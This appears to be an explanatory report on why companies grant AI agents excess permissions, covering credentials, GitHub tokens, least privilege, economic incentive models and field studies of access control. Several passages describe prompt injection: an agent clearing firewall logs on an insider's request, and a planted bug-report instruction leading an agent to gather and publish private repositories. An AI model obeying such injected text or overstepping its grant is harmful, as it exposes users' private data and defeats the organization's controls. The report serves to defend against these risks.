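# Why organizations give AI agents more access than they need, and what reduces it

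## What an AI agent is allowed to do, and how excess access arises

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools and credentials and chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. Companies use agents to fix code, answer customers, handle purchasing and sort through security alerts. These tasks require permissions, each of which is the authority to perform one operation on one resource, such as deleting files in a given store. A credential is a key, token or certificate that lets its holder use a set of permissions. Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of systems and procedures that control who or what is allowed to do what. Accounts that belong to software, including agents, are called non-human identities.

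Companies often give agents broader permissions than their tasks require, and rarely take them back. These permissions determine how much damage an agent can do when something goes wrong. A model can misread its instructions, or an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a plausible hypothetical case. A company lets an agent write anywhere in the file system so that it can install software patches. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

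### Where the authority comes from

An agent can get its authority in three ways. First, an administrator can register it as a separate account, with its own roles and log entries. Second, a team can give it the key to a service account that other programs already use. This takes little effort because the account and its permissions are already set up, but nobody can then tell from the logs which program did what, and withdrawing the key cuts off every program that relies on it. Third, the agent can use delegated access, acting with a person's permissions instead of its own. The person approves the connection, and the agent receives a token tied to that person's account, usually through the OAuth standard. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),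 names OAuth as the primary method of authorizing agents under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which agents find and call external tools.

An agent with its own identity may serve some people who have less access than it does. A junior employee can then get the agent to do something the employee could not do directly, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Delegation prevents this because the agent can do no more than its user. But unless someone restricts the token, it gives the agent all of the user's access, including access the user got years ago and forgot about.

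Teams also mix up these arrangements. In a July 2026 post on least privilege for agents, Microsoft, which sells identity-management software, wrote that teams consistently fail to decide whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's, or a blend of the two. The ambiguity becomes apparent after an incident, when the logs record which tool ran but not who authorized it.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) of one project on GitHub, the code-hosting service. The language model reads the request and descriptions of the available tools, then produces a structured call that names a tool, a project and some arguments. The program that hosts the model passes this call to a tool server, here GitHub's own MCP server, which attaches a credential called a token and sends the request to GitHub. GitHub decides whether to allow the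 request by checking that the token is genuine, that its owner can reach this project, and that the token covers this operation. GitHub returns the issues or an error, the model reads the result, and the cycle may repeat many times.

That check covers only the token and the operation. GitHub treats a call that deletes a file the same way whether the user wanted the file gone, the model misunderstood, or a stranger planted the instruction in a bug report. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that access should be decided at the tool call, based on whose authority the agent is using and for what task. A valid token doesn't establish either. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn about software that checks permissions only once, at start-up, and keeps reusing the result, so that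 an attacker who arrives later can act on the earlier approval.

### Least privilege, and two ways of missing it

Security engineers judge a grant of access by the principle of least privilege. In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that a program with fewer privileges does less damage when it errs. They also pointed out that when fewer programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer to audit if someone misuses it.

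Least privilege was one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, and two of the others bear on why people fall short of it. One is to start from no access and justify each grant, because designers of a large system will always think too little about some of its parts. The other is that protection has to be easy to use. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted that people who must translate what they want to protect into a radically different specification language will make errors. People face this problem when they try to turn "let it help with the website" into a list of cloud permissions.

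An agent can end up with too much access from the start or by degrees. Over-provisioning means granting more than the task needs at the outset. The agencies' examples are a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings instead of just the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Permission creep is the growth of excess over time, as people add permissions and do not remove old ones. Microsoft describes how this goes. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because its first job is to find problems. Later the team wants it to fix them as well, which takes write access, and instead of redesigning the role the team grants something broader than it intended and moves on. (Usage varies: the agencies apply "scope creep" to the calendar bot too, whose permissions were too broad from its first day.)

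A stricter default when someone creates an account would have helped with the calendar bot but not with Microsoft's example, where the trouble came later. Both cases leave the organization with unneeded standing privilege, meaning permissions that the agent holds continuously, whether or not it is using them. An access review, in which a manager or owner periodically confirms or removes permissions, could catch either problem if the reviewer knows what the agent needs. Neither publication measures how often these problems occur. The agencies use hypothetical scenarios, and Microsoft reports a "common pattern" without figures.

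### Breadth, duration and number of holders

The amount of access depends on how much a credential permits, how long it stays valid, and how many identities hold it. An organization can reduce any one of these without changing the other two, so a claim to have reduced privileges means little unless the organization says which one it reduced.

A long-lived credential stays valid until someone revokes or replaces it. Switching to a short-lived credential greatly reduces its duration but doesn't narrow what the agent can do. For example, GitHub lets a company register a piece of software as an app, whose tokens expire after one hour. If the app may write to every repository (a project's store of code and history), an attacker who hijacks the agent can still write to all of them during that hour, and can probably get the agent to fetch a new token when the hour is up. Keyless authentication,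 in which a program proves its identity to obtain a short-lived credential and stores no permanent key, has the same limit. Just-in-time access goes further because the permission itself begins when a task needs it and ends automatically afterwards.

The reverse case is a token that can read only one repository but never expires. It can do little harm, but a thief can use it years later. Deleting forty idle service accounts out of fifty usefully reduces the number of holders, but the remaining ten have as much access as before. Splitting one shared key into ten separate keys does not reduce the number of agents with access, but it lets a company cut off one agent without stopping the other nine.

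Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, combine breadth and duration into one measure as part of a proposal to charge agents for the access they hold. They give each permission a weight for what it can change (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, in their illustration) and let $e_t$ be the total weight an agent holds above its normal baseline at time $t$. The measure is then

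$$\int e_t \, dt,$$

which they call authority-time. Write access for 6 minutes scores less than a third of write access for 20. The weights are arbitrary, as they concede, and the total bounds exposure and not harm: an agent can leak a secret in seconds.

### The GitHub token

A worked example in the same paper shows how sensible people end up with the broad credential. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a personal access token, a string that stands in for a password. GitHub offers two kinds of token, and the older "classic" kind takes broad scopes. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the repo scope covers reading and writing code in public and private repositories, managing collaborators, and some organization resources, such as team memberships.

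Parkinson and colleagues count roughly 40 tools that that token gives the agent access to, 16 of them able to write, and all of them work in any repository the user can access. The tool list that GitHub (2026) published in June supports their count. In the default configuration, the repo scope gives access to 39 tools, and the 16 that can write include ones that delete files, push code and merge changes into a project. Turning on more groups of tools raises the count, since the same scope also covers starting automated workflows and reading alerts about leaked secrets.

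Summarizing one repository's issues takes two of these tools, one to list the issues and one to read them, and both are read-only. Any other access is excess for this task.

Some of that excess comes from GitHub's scopes, not from the user. Both read-only tools require the repo scope, and GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* notes that scopes cannot grant read-only access to source code. So a user with a classic token who wants an agent to read a private project's issues must also give it permission to change the project's code.

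Hiding tools from the agent does not change this. The server's read-only mode removes the tools that write but leaves the token unchanged, so an agent that can run commands on a machine where the token is stored in a settings file can still use it to write. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. The list of visible tools can also overstate the agent's access. Since January 2026, GitHub (2026) has hidden the tools that a classic token does not permit, but with the newer kind of token the agent sees every tool, and GitHub refuses the calls that the token does not cover.

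GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends the newer, fine-grained tokens wherever possible. With these, the user picks the repositories and the individual permissions. A token that can only read the one repository fits the summarizing task. It would also have stopped a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories.

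Then the user asks the agent to fix a failing build, the automated run that compiles and tests the code. That takes write access, so GitHub rejects the request. The next task may involve a different repository, and GitHub rejects that request too. Each time, the user has to go back to the settings page and choose an expiry date, an owner, repositories and permissions. If the organization requires approval, the new token can read only public material until an administrator approves it. Each user can have at most 50 fine-grained tokens. These tokens also can't do everything a classic token can. For example, they don't work across several organizations at once or with GitHub's Checks interface, one of the places an agent would look to find out why a build failed.

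The classic token has none of these problems and works for all three tasks. According to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*, the default policy makes fine-grained tokens expire within 366 days but doesn't require classic tokens to expire. GitHub does delete tokens that go unused for a year, but this doesn't affect an agent that uses its token every day. The option that takes the least effort therefore also gives the agent the broadest access for the longest time.

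### Why an agent's needs are hard to list in advance

Listing all three tasks at the start is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program, because an agent works out its actions as it goes. An ordinary program's calls to other systems are in its code, so an engineer can, at least in principle, identify them by reading the code or watching the program run for a month. Surapani and colleagues list what can come between the user's request to an agent and the eventual call: planning steps, retrieved documents, the output of earlier tools, sub-agents, and arguments that the model made up. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". According to NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the institute has since released a summary of the replies and is still taking comments.

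A fixed set of permissions gives an agent excess access even when the organization knows every task in advance. Let $N_i$ be the permissions that task $i$ needs. A fixed grant $G$ that supports every task has to contain all of the $N_i$, so during task $i$ the agent holds at least everything that the other tasks need and this one does not. In the GitHub case, an agent with a grant wide enough for all three tasks can rewrite code while it is summarizing bug reports. This surplus grows as the work becomes more varied, even if nobody makes a mistake. An agent can therefore satisfy least privilege over a year, because it used every permission at some point, while still having more access than it needed during each task. Permissions also add up across systems. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, each low-risk by itself,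 which together allow actions that no one approved as a whole.

The natural way to avoid excess access is to change an agent's permissions as its work changes, but Saltzer and Schroeder had already recognized why this is hard. Specifying who may access what is relatively easy as long as nothing changes. Letting running programs request changes adds much more complexity, and revoking a permission in the middle of a job can badly disrupt whoever is using it.

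Unpredictability cannot fully explain excess access. The calendar bot's purpose was clear, and its makers could have limited it to one person's meetings, but they did not. Perhaps they did not know what access it needed, or what they had already granted. Or they may have known and decided that narrower access was not worth a few hours' work. In the agencies' scenario of an over-privileged purchasing agent, the company grants broad access "to reduce friction". Incentives may also play a part, if the team that grants the access gets credit for a quick launch and someone else bears the consequences of a breach. Or no one may be responsible for removing permissions, as in the pilot projects Microsoft describes, where a team grants an administrator role to get started and never revisits it.

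These explanations are so far guesses from people who advise on security, one of whom has products to sell. The differences between them matter because they call for different remedies. A report of unused permissions helps an owner who did not know about them, but it does little for one who knew and was too busy to remove them, and it does not help when an agent has no owner to read it.

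## Economic models of why teams grant broad access

A team that limits its agent's access must spend engineers' time up front and launch later. The loss from broad access may never happen, and if it does, it comes later and most of it falls on others, including the security staff who clean up, the customers whose data leaks, and the company that pays the fines. A team that knows its agent has too much access can therefore still have good reason, from its own point of view, to leave it that way.

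Organizations granted more access than necessary long before AI agents existed. Schneier (2009), in *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*, describes a British tax official who in 2007 had to send government auditors a couple of thousand sample records from a database covering every child in the country. The official mailed disks containing the whole database, with 25 million people in it, because copying everything was easier than picking out the sample, and the disks were lost. Schneier argues that organizations similarly tend to give employees too much access, because getting the job done matters most to them. Employees complain the same day if too little access stops them from working, but they rarely complain about having too much.

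### A worked example

Suppose a support team wants an agent to answer billing questions. (All the figures are invented.) Working out which permissions the agent needs takes an engineer six hours at $100 an hour and delays the launch by three days, each worth $500 to the team. Scoping the agent's access costs $2,100 in total. Broad access would let the agent start today but raise the yearly chance of a $1 million loss by 0.5 percentage points, adding an expected loss of $5,000 a year.

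The company should pay for the scoping because it comes out $2,900 ahead in the first year alone. But the team bears only 10% of any loss, so its share of the avoided loss is $500, less than the $2,100 cost of scoping, and it grants broad access.

In general, a team that looks only at its own costs grants broad access when

$$c > s\,p\,L,$$

where $c$ is the cost of scoping, $p$ the added yearly chance of a loss, $L$ the size of the loss, and $s$ the share of it that the team bears. For the company as a whole, $s$ is 1.

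The team would scope access if it bore more than 42% of losses, or if scoping cost less than $500. Most of the $2,100 scoping cost comes from delay, so quicker approval would help more than cheaper engineering. Quicker approval alone would not be enough, though, because the six hours of work would still cost $600.

Because the team scopes access only once but the risk recurs every year, scoping becomes more worthwhile the longer the agent runs. A team that bears 10% of the risk would have to expect the agent to run for more than four years before that risk outweighed the work of scoping. People who expect to have changed jobs by then have reason to count even less of the risk.

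If the agent's tasks keep changing and the team has to redo the scoping three times a year, the work costs $6,300. That is more than the $5,000 risk, so broad access becomes the better choice for the company too. Broad access is also the better choice if the added chance of a loss is below 0.21% instead of 0.5%, and no company can estimate such a number that precisely. An outsider therefore can't tell from a team's decision to grant broad access whether the team is pushing a risk onto others or has judged, rightly or wrongly, that the risk is small.

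### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (2008) argues that people become less willing to do security work as they are asked to do more of it. The example instead treats $2,100 of work as the same burden whenever it arises. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. They concluded that people weigh a rule's burdens and benefits to them personally, and are willing to make only a limited effort for the organization's sake. Every password change and approval form uses up some of that willingness. Once it is gone, people comply only when compliance is easy or someone enforces it, and otherwise find a way around the rule.

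If that is right, a team that bears half the losses might still skip the scoping because it is the month's fifth security request. A company could then get more agents scoped by dropping a useless rule somewhere else. Seventeen interviews can show how people explain their choices, but not how large the budget is or how fast it recovers, so nobody can yet give it a value in the inequality above.

In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that people are often right to ignore security advice. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it, but only a few of them would have been harmed without it. In one of his examples, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice that stopped the attack completely would save the average user six minutes a year, so following it is worthwhile only if it takes less than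 about one second a day.

Scoping passes this test in the billing example. A company with 200 such agents would spend $420,000 to scope them all and would avoid one $1 million loss a year on average. If the loss were $300,000, scoping would fail the test, and requiring every team to scope every agent would waste money. Real companies have both kinds of agent, some that can alter the payroll and some that can only look things up in a manual. Herley's reasoning supports focusing on the agents that could do the most damage rather than applying least privilege everywhere.

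### Letting employees raise their own access

Xia Zhao and M. Eric Johnson, two business-school researchers, looked for rules under which a self-interested employee would do what the firm wants. Their model, in Zhao and Johnson (2010), *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The idea came from a month that Johnson spent studying a large investment bank, according to Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash*, an account by Johnson's own school. At that bank, between 50% and 90% of employees had access to more data than they needed. (Schneier gives the same range as Johnson's estimate for large organizations in general, which is a lot to rest on one bank.)

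In the model, the firm gives each employee a base level of access. An employee sometimes needs more for a task, such as answering a customer's question that requires another department's files. The firm can't see this need, but the employee can, and is allowed to raise their own access without asking anyone. Later the firm audits these escalations and penalizes employees who abused them. It also rewards employees who used the access well, because otherwise they would have little reason to take the risk.

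A simplified version, in different notation from Zhao and Johnson's, shows why the firm needs both rewards and penalties. Let $G$ be what an employee would gain from abusing an escalation, $q$ the chance of an audit and $F$ the penalty. If audits always recognize abuse, it doesn't pay when

$$qF > G.$$

If auditors check one escalation in twenty, the penalty has to be more than twenty times the gain. But auditors also make mistakes. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that an audit mistakes honest use for abuse, $k$ the effort of doing the extra work and $R$ the employee's reward for it. An honest employee escalates only when

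$$R > k + \epsilon qF.$$

Harsher penalties therefore deter abuse but also discourage honest staff, who go back to leaving the customer's question unanswered. A firm that sets the expected penalty just high enough to stop abuse still has to offer a reward above $k + \epsilon G$, and this minimum rises as the audits become less accurate.

Zhao and Johnson find that a policy of escalation, audits and incentives can control both over-entitlement (more access than the job needs) and under-entitlement (less). This doesn't mean that base access should be as small as possible. If most of a department opens the same file every week, auditing each escalation costs more than including the file in base access.

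In the billing example, self-escalation would mainly save the $1,500 cost of delay. The team could launch with a rough guess at what access the agent needs and correct it whenever the agent was denied access. This makes narrow access cheaper, even if no one cares more about breaches.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Employees have to want the reward and fear the penalty. The firm has to know what a seized opportunity is worth, and Salim, Reid and colleagues (2013), in *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control*, doubt that firms can work this out in practice. The firm also has to be able to tolerate any damage done before the audit, which is presumably why Zhao and Johnson warn against using the scheme for a firm's most sensitive information.

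Audits must also keep up with escalations. Salim and colleagues cite research on eight Norwegian hospitals where staff could override a denial of access to a patient's record. About 74% of staff had this power, and overrides accounted for 17% of all record accesses, too many to monitor in practice. In the simplified model, $q$ had fallen close to zero, and no hospital can set a large enough penalty to compensate. Zhao and Johnson proved that suitable incentives exist in their model, but they did not show that a firm could find them or keep them working.

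### Putting a price on access

The billing team would also choose narrow access if it had to bear more of the losses, but a company can hardly charge a support team $420,000 after a breach. It could instead charge the team a yearly fee in advance for broad access. The team already counts $500 of the yearly risk, so any fee above $1,600 would make it choose narrow access in the first year. A fee of $4,500 would make it face the whole expected loss.

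Security researchers reached a similar idea from the opposite complaint, that people had too little access. In December 2004, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported on how intelligence agencies share secrets. They wanted risk "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)" rather than minimized, so that as much information as possible would flow, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2004). They proposed judging each transaction by its own risk instead of by the document's classification. For example, showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy, as The Washington Times (2004) reported from the study.

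Parkinson and colleagues trace priced access to the JASON report. Its unit was a risk token, equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day. Riskier access, such as a paper copy, would require more tokens, which would give people a reason to read on screen instead. Agencies could issue new tokens each year, and anyone who needed more would ask a manager. FAS objected that the report ignored both the obstacles to replacing the old system and the ways secrecy serves agencies' political and bureaucratic interests. The billing team presents a similar problem, because the people who would have to adopt a price on access benefit from getting it free.

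In 2007 Cheng and colleagues proposed a zone between "allow" and "deny" in which people could spend tokens on access that the rules would otherwise refuse. People with higher clearance got more tokens, and Salim and colleagues point out that a trusted official who turns malicious can then do considerable damage. In 2010 Liu and colleagues proposed rewarding employees who finished a job under their risk budget and punishing those who exceeded it. But the budget covered only exceptional access, not the permissions that employees already held, which are the ones that accumulate.

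Salim and colleagues charge for ordinary access as well. They start from role-based access control, the common arrangement in which an administrator attaches permissions to roles such as nurse or intern. Each task gets a cost equal to the worst damage someone could do with it. If a leaked patient record costs a hospital 2 units, a query that returns up to 10 records costs 20, and one that returns up to 100 costs 200. A role's weight $W$ is the sum of its tasks' costs. Performing a task of cost $C$ through that role then has the price

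$$C + \frac{W}{C} - 1,$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A task of cost 10 is priced at 10 through a role that contains nothing else and at 11 through a role of weight 20. Tasks outside a user's roles are available too, at a multiple of the normal price. In the paper's example, an intern with 200 units a week pays 35 for a task that would normally be priced at 7.

This gives users a reason to request fewer permissions. Normally they have reason to request as many as possible, since spare ones do them no harm. Here each spare permission makes the role heavier, which raises the price of the tasks the user needs. But the effect is weak. Using a role with twice the weight of the task adds one unit to the price whether the task costs 10 or 1,000, so the increase is proportionally smallest for the most dangerous tasks. The limit on spending probably matters more, because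 someone who steals a nurse's password can take only as many records as the remaining budget will buy.

Salim and colleagues did not test the scheme on real users. They were unsure whether people would avoid access they needed, for fear of running short later, or rush to use up their budget before it expired.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues adapted these budgets to agents in a 2026 proposal called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a limit its owner sets. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills by the minute. A separate program, the issuer, hands out the agent's credentials and tracks the budget. It shows the agent how much of the budget each action would use and how much its unused permissions are using, and the agent can return permissions early to save budget. When a loan expires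 or the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws the extra access.

The cost per minute at time $t$ is

$$\rho_t = M_t \sum_g h_g\, w_g,$$

where the sum runs over every permission $g$ that the agent has borrowed. The weight $w_g$ is again 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests, including refused ones.

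The multiplier $M_t$ depends on how close the agent is to a combination that the company forbids. In the main example, that combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. An agent with one of the three pays 1.5 times the basic rate, and an agent with two pays 3 times. The issuer will not grant the third at any price. Giving back a permission does not lower the multiplier within the same session, because an agent that has read private data may still have it after losing access to the file.

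The coding assistant has to fix a failing build in a public GitHub repository. It has already read public bug reports, which anyone could have written, so its multiplier is 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository would let it send data out, which raises the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together then use 12 units a minute, or 14 with the surcharge for a repeated request. An agent that reads for six minutes to find the fault, adds write access for six minutes to fix it, and then gives up both permissions uses 93 units. An agent that requests both permissions at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes uses 240, out of a budget of 600.

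In the other scenario, the agent reads an instruction hidden in a bug report to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute. The cost climbs from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3, and by the ninth request the budget can't support another loan. The owner receives the remaining requests in a single message, which looks odd because it lists 22 private repositories for a job that was supposed to summarize bug reports. Soon afterwards the budget runs out and the agent loses all its borrowed access.

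By then the agent has been able to read eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. The flat ban on the forbidden combination, not the price, kept the code from getting out by blocking the agent's attempt to publish. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this. A company could impose such a ban without a budget, so the case for prices must rest on limiting how much a hijacked agent can reach and on steering ordinary work towards narrower access.

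The budget does cap exposure. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, an agent can't accumulate more than 900 weighted minutes of extra access in an hour, which is equivalent to reading 15 repositories for the whole hour. The multipliers usually make the actual figure lower, while extra credit from the owner or a delay in withdrawing access can push it higher. The cap holds only if every credential the agent can reach goes through the issuer, because the budget doesn't count access through other credentials, such as a forgotten token in a settings file.

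Elastic least privilege is untested. Parkinson and colleagues have not built the issuer, and the figures for both scenarios come from a short simulation with settings they chose so that the scheme's behaviour would be easy to see.

### Which assumptions fail for agents

Salim and colleagues expect a nurse to save budget because people who run out early are more likely to face an audit. Zhao and Johnson's penalties also rely on fear of audits. An agent has no such fear, so Parkinson and colleagues have the issuer cut off access when the budget runs out, whatever the agent does. They also expect running out to matter to an agent, since it stops the task. This may be true of an agent pursuing its user's goal, but an agent following an attacker's planted instructions has no reason to save budget for the user's next task.

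Past conduct is also less informative for agents than for people. Salim and colleagues reduce the budget of a user whose record suggests misuse, which is sensible if a person's intentions change slowly. But an agent can work properly for a year and then start copying private files because of one sentence on a web page. A good record means that the agent has not yet read such a sentence, or has resisted the ones it read, and is weak evidence that it will resist the next one.

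Another objection to priced access is that people would soon tire of weighing a price at every click. A program can compare prices for every action it considers, although only experiments can show whether language models act on them. Users might also rush to spend what is left of their budget before a deadline, but a budget that refills continuously gives them no reason to.

Rewards and penalties can still influence the people who deploy the agent. A manager who has to explain an agent's excess access at a quarterly review, or pay for it from the team's budget, is in much the same position as Zhao and Johnson's employee. The company needs to know which team is responsible for which agent to apply these incentives, and a shared service account makes that difficult.

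Elastic least privilege charges the agent rather than the team, so it leaves the team's incentives mostly unchanged. The owner chooses the agent's baseline and outer limit, and isn't charged for choosing generous ones. A tight setting interrupts the owner with requests, while a loose one causes no trouble until something goes wrong. The billing team, which still bears only a tenth of any loss, would presumably pick the loose one. It could not allow the forbidden combinations, because the company's security staff set those. But the security staff also have a lopsided incentive, because people will blame them for a breach while somebody else bears the cost of a late launch.

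## Field studies of how organizations grant and review access

Researchers who interviewed and observed the people who run access control found less deliberation than the economic models assume. Those models assume that somebody knows what an account can do and decides that narrowing it is not worth the trouble. In some organizations nobody could say who had access to what, and the mistakes that got fixed were mostly those that had stopped somebody from working. Nearly all of this research concerns employees, though a 2026 study questioned people who use AI agents.

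### Copied and leftover access

Sinclair, Smith and colleagues (2007) took the closest look at a single company in *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*. They interviewed IT professionals on visits to several retail and investment banks, and some of the team spent three weeks inside the security group of one investment bank.

Large investment banks had thousands of information systems and millions of entitlements (permissions). Working out which entitlements a new employee needed was slow, so a common request was to copy those of whoever in the department had the most. That colleague had probably picked up some of them in earlier jobs. If so, the new employee started with excess permissions that the colleague had accumulated over years.

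Employees also changed roles often. One group of 3,000 people had 1,000 changes to its organizational structure within a few months. Each move brought new access, and the banks seldom removed the old access. Sinclair and colleagues give the example of an accounts payable clerk who keeps the ability to write checks after a promotion so that he can help at busy times. If his new job also lets him edit or delete the records of those checks, he can steal money and hide the theft, even though each permission was reasonable when it was granted.

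The French bank Société Générale reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) recounts that an employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them, and the bank had not removed his old access.

The estimate Schneier reported, that 50% to 90% of staff have excess access, probably comes from the fieldwork at the banks, where Johnson was one of the researchers. The 2007 wording is much narrower. People had told the researchers of examples in which 50% to 90% of those with access to a particular data store also kept access to information they no longer needed. Because these were selected examples about certain data stores, they don't give a rate for employees in general. Johnson may have had better evidence by 2009, but Schneier mentions none.

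In 2007, IT staff joked that they could trace a person's career from their entitlements. According to Schneier, Johnson could later predict how long someone had worked at a large organization from how much access they had. That would be direct evidence of permission creep, but Schneier doesn't say how accurate the predictions were.

### Refusals get noticed and excess does not

In *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational*, Bartsch (2012) analyzed interviews with 118 managers and staff at one European multinational. The interviews covered compliance with security rules in general, and 75 interviewees raised problems with permissions. Bartsch also published the study as *How users bypass access control* with Angela Sasse, who helped develop the compliance budget.

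The interviewees mentioned missing permissions 40 times and excess permissions 16 times. These counts don't show that the company gave people too little access more often than too much, because employees notice immediately when they can't open a file and remember it, but may never learn that they have access to 50 folders they don't need. Bartsch also warns against treating the counts as representative, because the participants may have selected themselves.

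Interviewees also mentioned getting around the controls 58 times, and 21 of those mentions were about sharing passwords. One employee said that a request for access could take months, so teams advised people to use somebody else's account. Sharing a password gives a colleague access to everything the account can reach, when they may have needed only one folder. The colleague then has more access than the company's records show, and the logs record their actions under the account owner's name.

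Administrators feel the same pressure, because they get the complaint. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017), in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, studied what administrators did after a system refused someone it should have let in. A correct fix allows the expected access and nothing more. Administrators often worked by trial and error instead, changing settings until the refusal went away, and many of the resulting fixes granted too much. According to *Multiview* (2023), a later paper on diagnosing such refusals, 38.1% of the cases that Xu and colleagues examined ended with a new security misconfiguration. (That is a share of the refusals they collected, not of all changes to permissions.)

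Xu and colleagues put much of the blame on error messages. Suppose a reporting program can't open a file, and the message reads only "access denied". The cause could be a setting on the file, its folder or the program's group, or a rule somewhere else. The administrator tries two or three changes without success, then lets every account on the system read the whole folder. The report runs and the user is satisfied. Neither of them would have seen any difference with a precise fix, because they checked only whether the error was gone.

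Nothing forces anyone to review the change afterwards, and *Multiview* points out that people may notice the excess access only after an attacker has used it. The paper proposes a program that tries out possible changes, looks for those that allow the request while granting as little else as possible, and reports how each would affect access across the whole system. The administrator could then check those effects as well as whether the error has gone away.

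Some organizations have stopped trying to match access to each person's needs. Sinclair and Smith (2008), in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, collected anecdotes from people in finance, medicine and energy. Several medical institutions let every clinician see any patient's data, because deciding who needs which records is too complex and a wrong refusal can be fatal. One power industry professional said that anyone in the control room can do anything, because nobody would have time to get authorization in an emergency. An oil refinery required a password to enter its control room, but somebody had written the password on the door.

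In these cases the organization may well be right, because a refusal in an emergency can do more harm than years of excess access. But the cases are anecdotes from people who, as Sinclair and Smith note, could get into trouble for admitting they broke a policy. They don't show how many workplaces are like this.

Sinclair (2013), in *Access Control In and For the Real World*, reports two qualitative studies of 52 people at four companies in finance, software and healthcare, and concludes that current practice is "dysfunctional at best". The problems a study finds depend partly on whom the researcher talks to, because IT staff come across accounts that nobody has cleaned up, while nurses mainly encounter refusals. In an earlier paper on a hospital, *Access Control Realities As Observed in a Clinical Medical Setting*, Sinclair and Smith (2012) explain that their corporate participants were mostly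 IT staff, while the hospital study included more end users.

### The people who decide and the people who make the change

To spot excess access, someone has to know both what an account can do and what its holder's job requires. Bauer and colleagues found that different people usually know these two things. They interviewed 13 administrators at two universities and three non-profit organizations. Eight of the 11 interviews were about physical access, such as swipe cards and keys, and three were about file systems. They covered both because administrators manage them through increasingly similar software. The interviews are weak evidence about large companies, and none included anyone from a for-profit firm.

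They distinguish policy makers, who decide who should have access, from policy implementers, who enter the decision in the system. The head of a laboratory, for example, knows who has left the project but typically can't see whose cards still open the door. The implementer can see that list but can't tell which names are out of date.

News of staff changes was often not passed on, and six interviewees described cases of this. One network administrator tried to disable accounts as soon as he heard that their holders had left, but he got complaints because the department had given the account to a replacement. A file administrator would send people to a folder's owner for approval and then learn that the owner had left the university. At one organization, the most complete record of who could do what was one employee's memory.

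It was also unclear who at the banks set access policy. Many employees reported to several managers at once, one for each project or function. Sinclair and colleagues write that when there is no obvious person to approve a request, IT can easily end up giving people whatever they ask for.

Even a designated decision-maker may have little basis for a decision. Bartsch's interviewees mentioned 13 times that people without the proper authority were making decisions. One said that the job had gone to whoever was best with computers. Interviewees mentioned 17 times that decisions ignored the consequences, including cases where someone signed a form just because the requester had brought one. A few people said that the company had no policy on who should get access, and interviewees twice mentioned that saying no to a colleague is unpleasant.

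The multinational had two systems for sharing documents, which divided this work differently. For the older shared folders, an employee filled in a form, and both the employee's manager and the person responsible for the folder had to approve it. On the newer SharePoint sites, an employee who was refused access clicked a link that emailed someone on the team running the site, who could grant access directly. Bartsch counted 59 mentions of trouble with procedures for the folders and 29 for SharePoint, while trouble with the decisions themselves came up 9 times for the folders and 23 for SharePoint. Moving the decision closer to the work seems to have made it quicker but more careless. The counts are small and aren't adjusted for how much people used each system.

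Bauer and colleagues would still let policy makers change access themselves, and would let implementers preview and approve the changes. In their earlier experiment, policy makers with a more flexible system wrote rules that were less permissive and better suited to their needs. So the carelessness on SharePoint may come partly from its confusing settings, which one interviewee blamed for mistakes, as well as from who was deciding.

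Two of the administrators had found ways to end people's access without waiting to be told that they had left. One university linked its card system to the registrar's records, so that people lost access automatically when they left. At one of the non-profits, an administrator set an end date for every temporary worker's access. Occasionally somebody extended a contract without telling him, and the worker got locked out. When access has an expiry date, forgetting to update it locks someone out, which somebody reports the same day, instead of leaving unneeded access in place.

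### Why access reviews become routine approval

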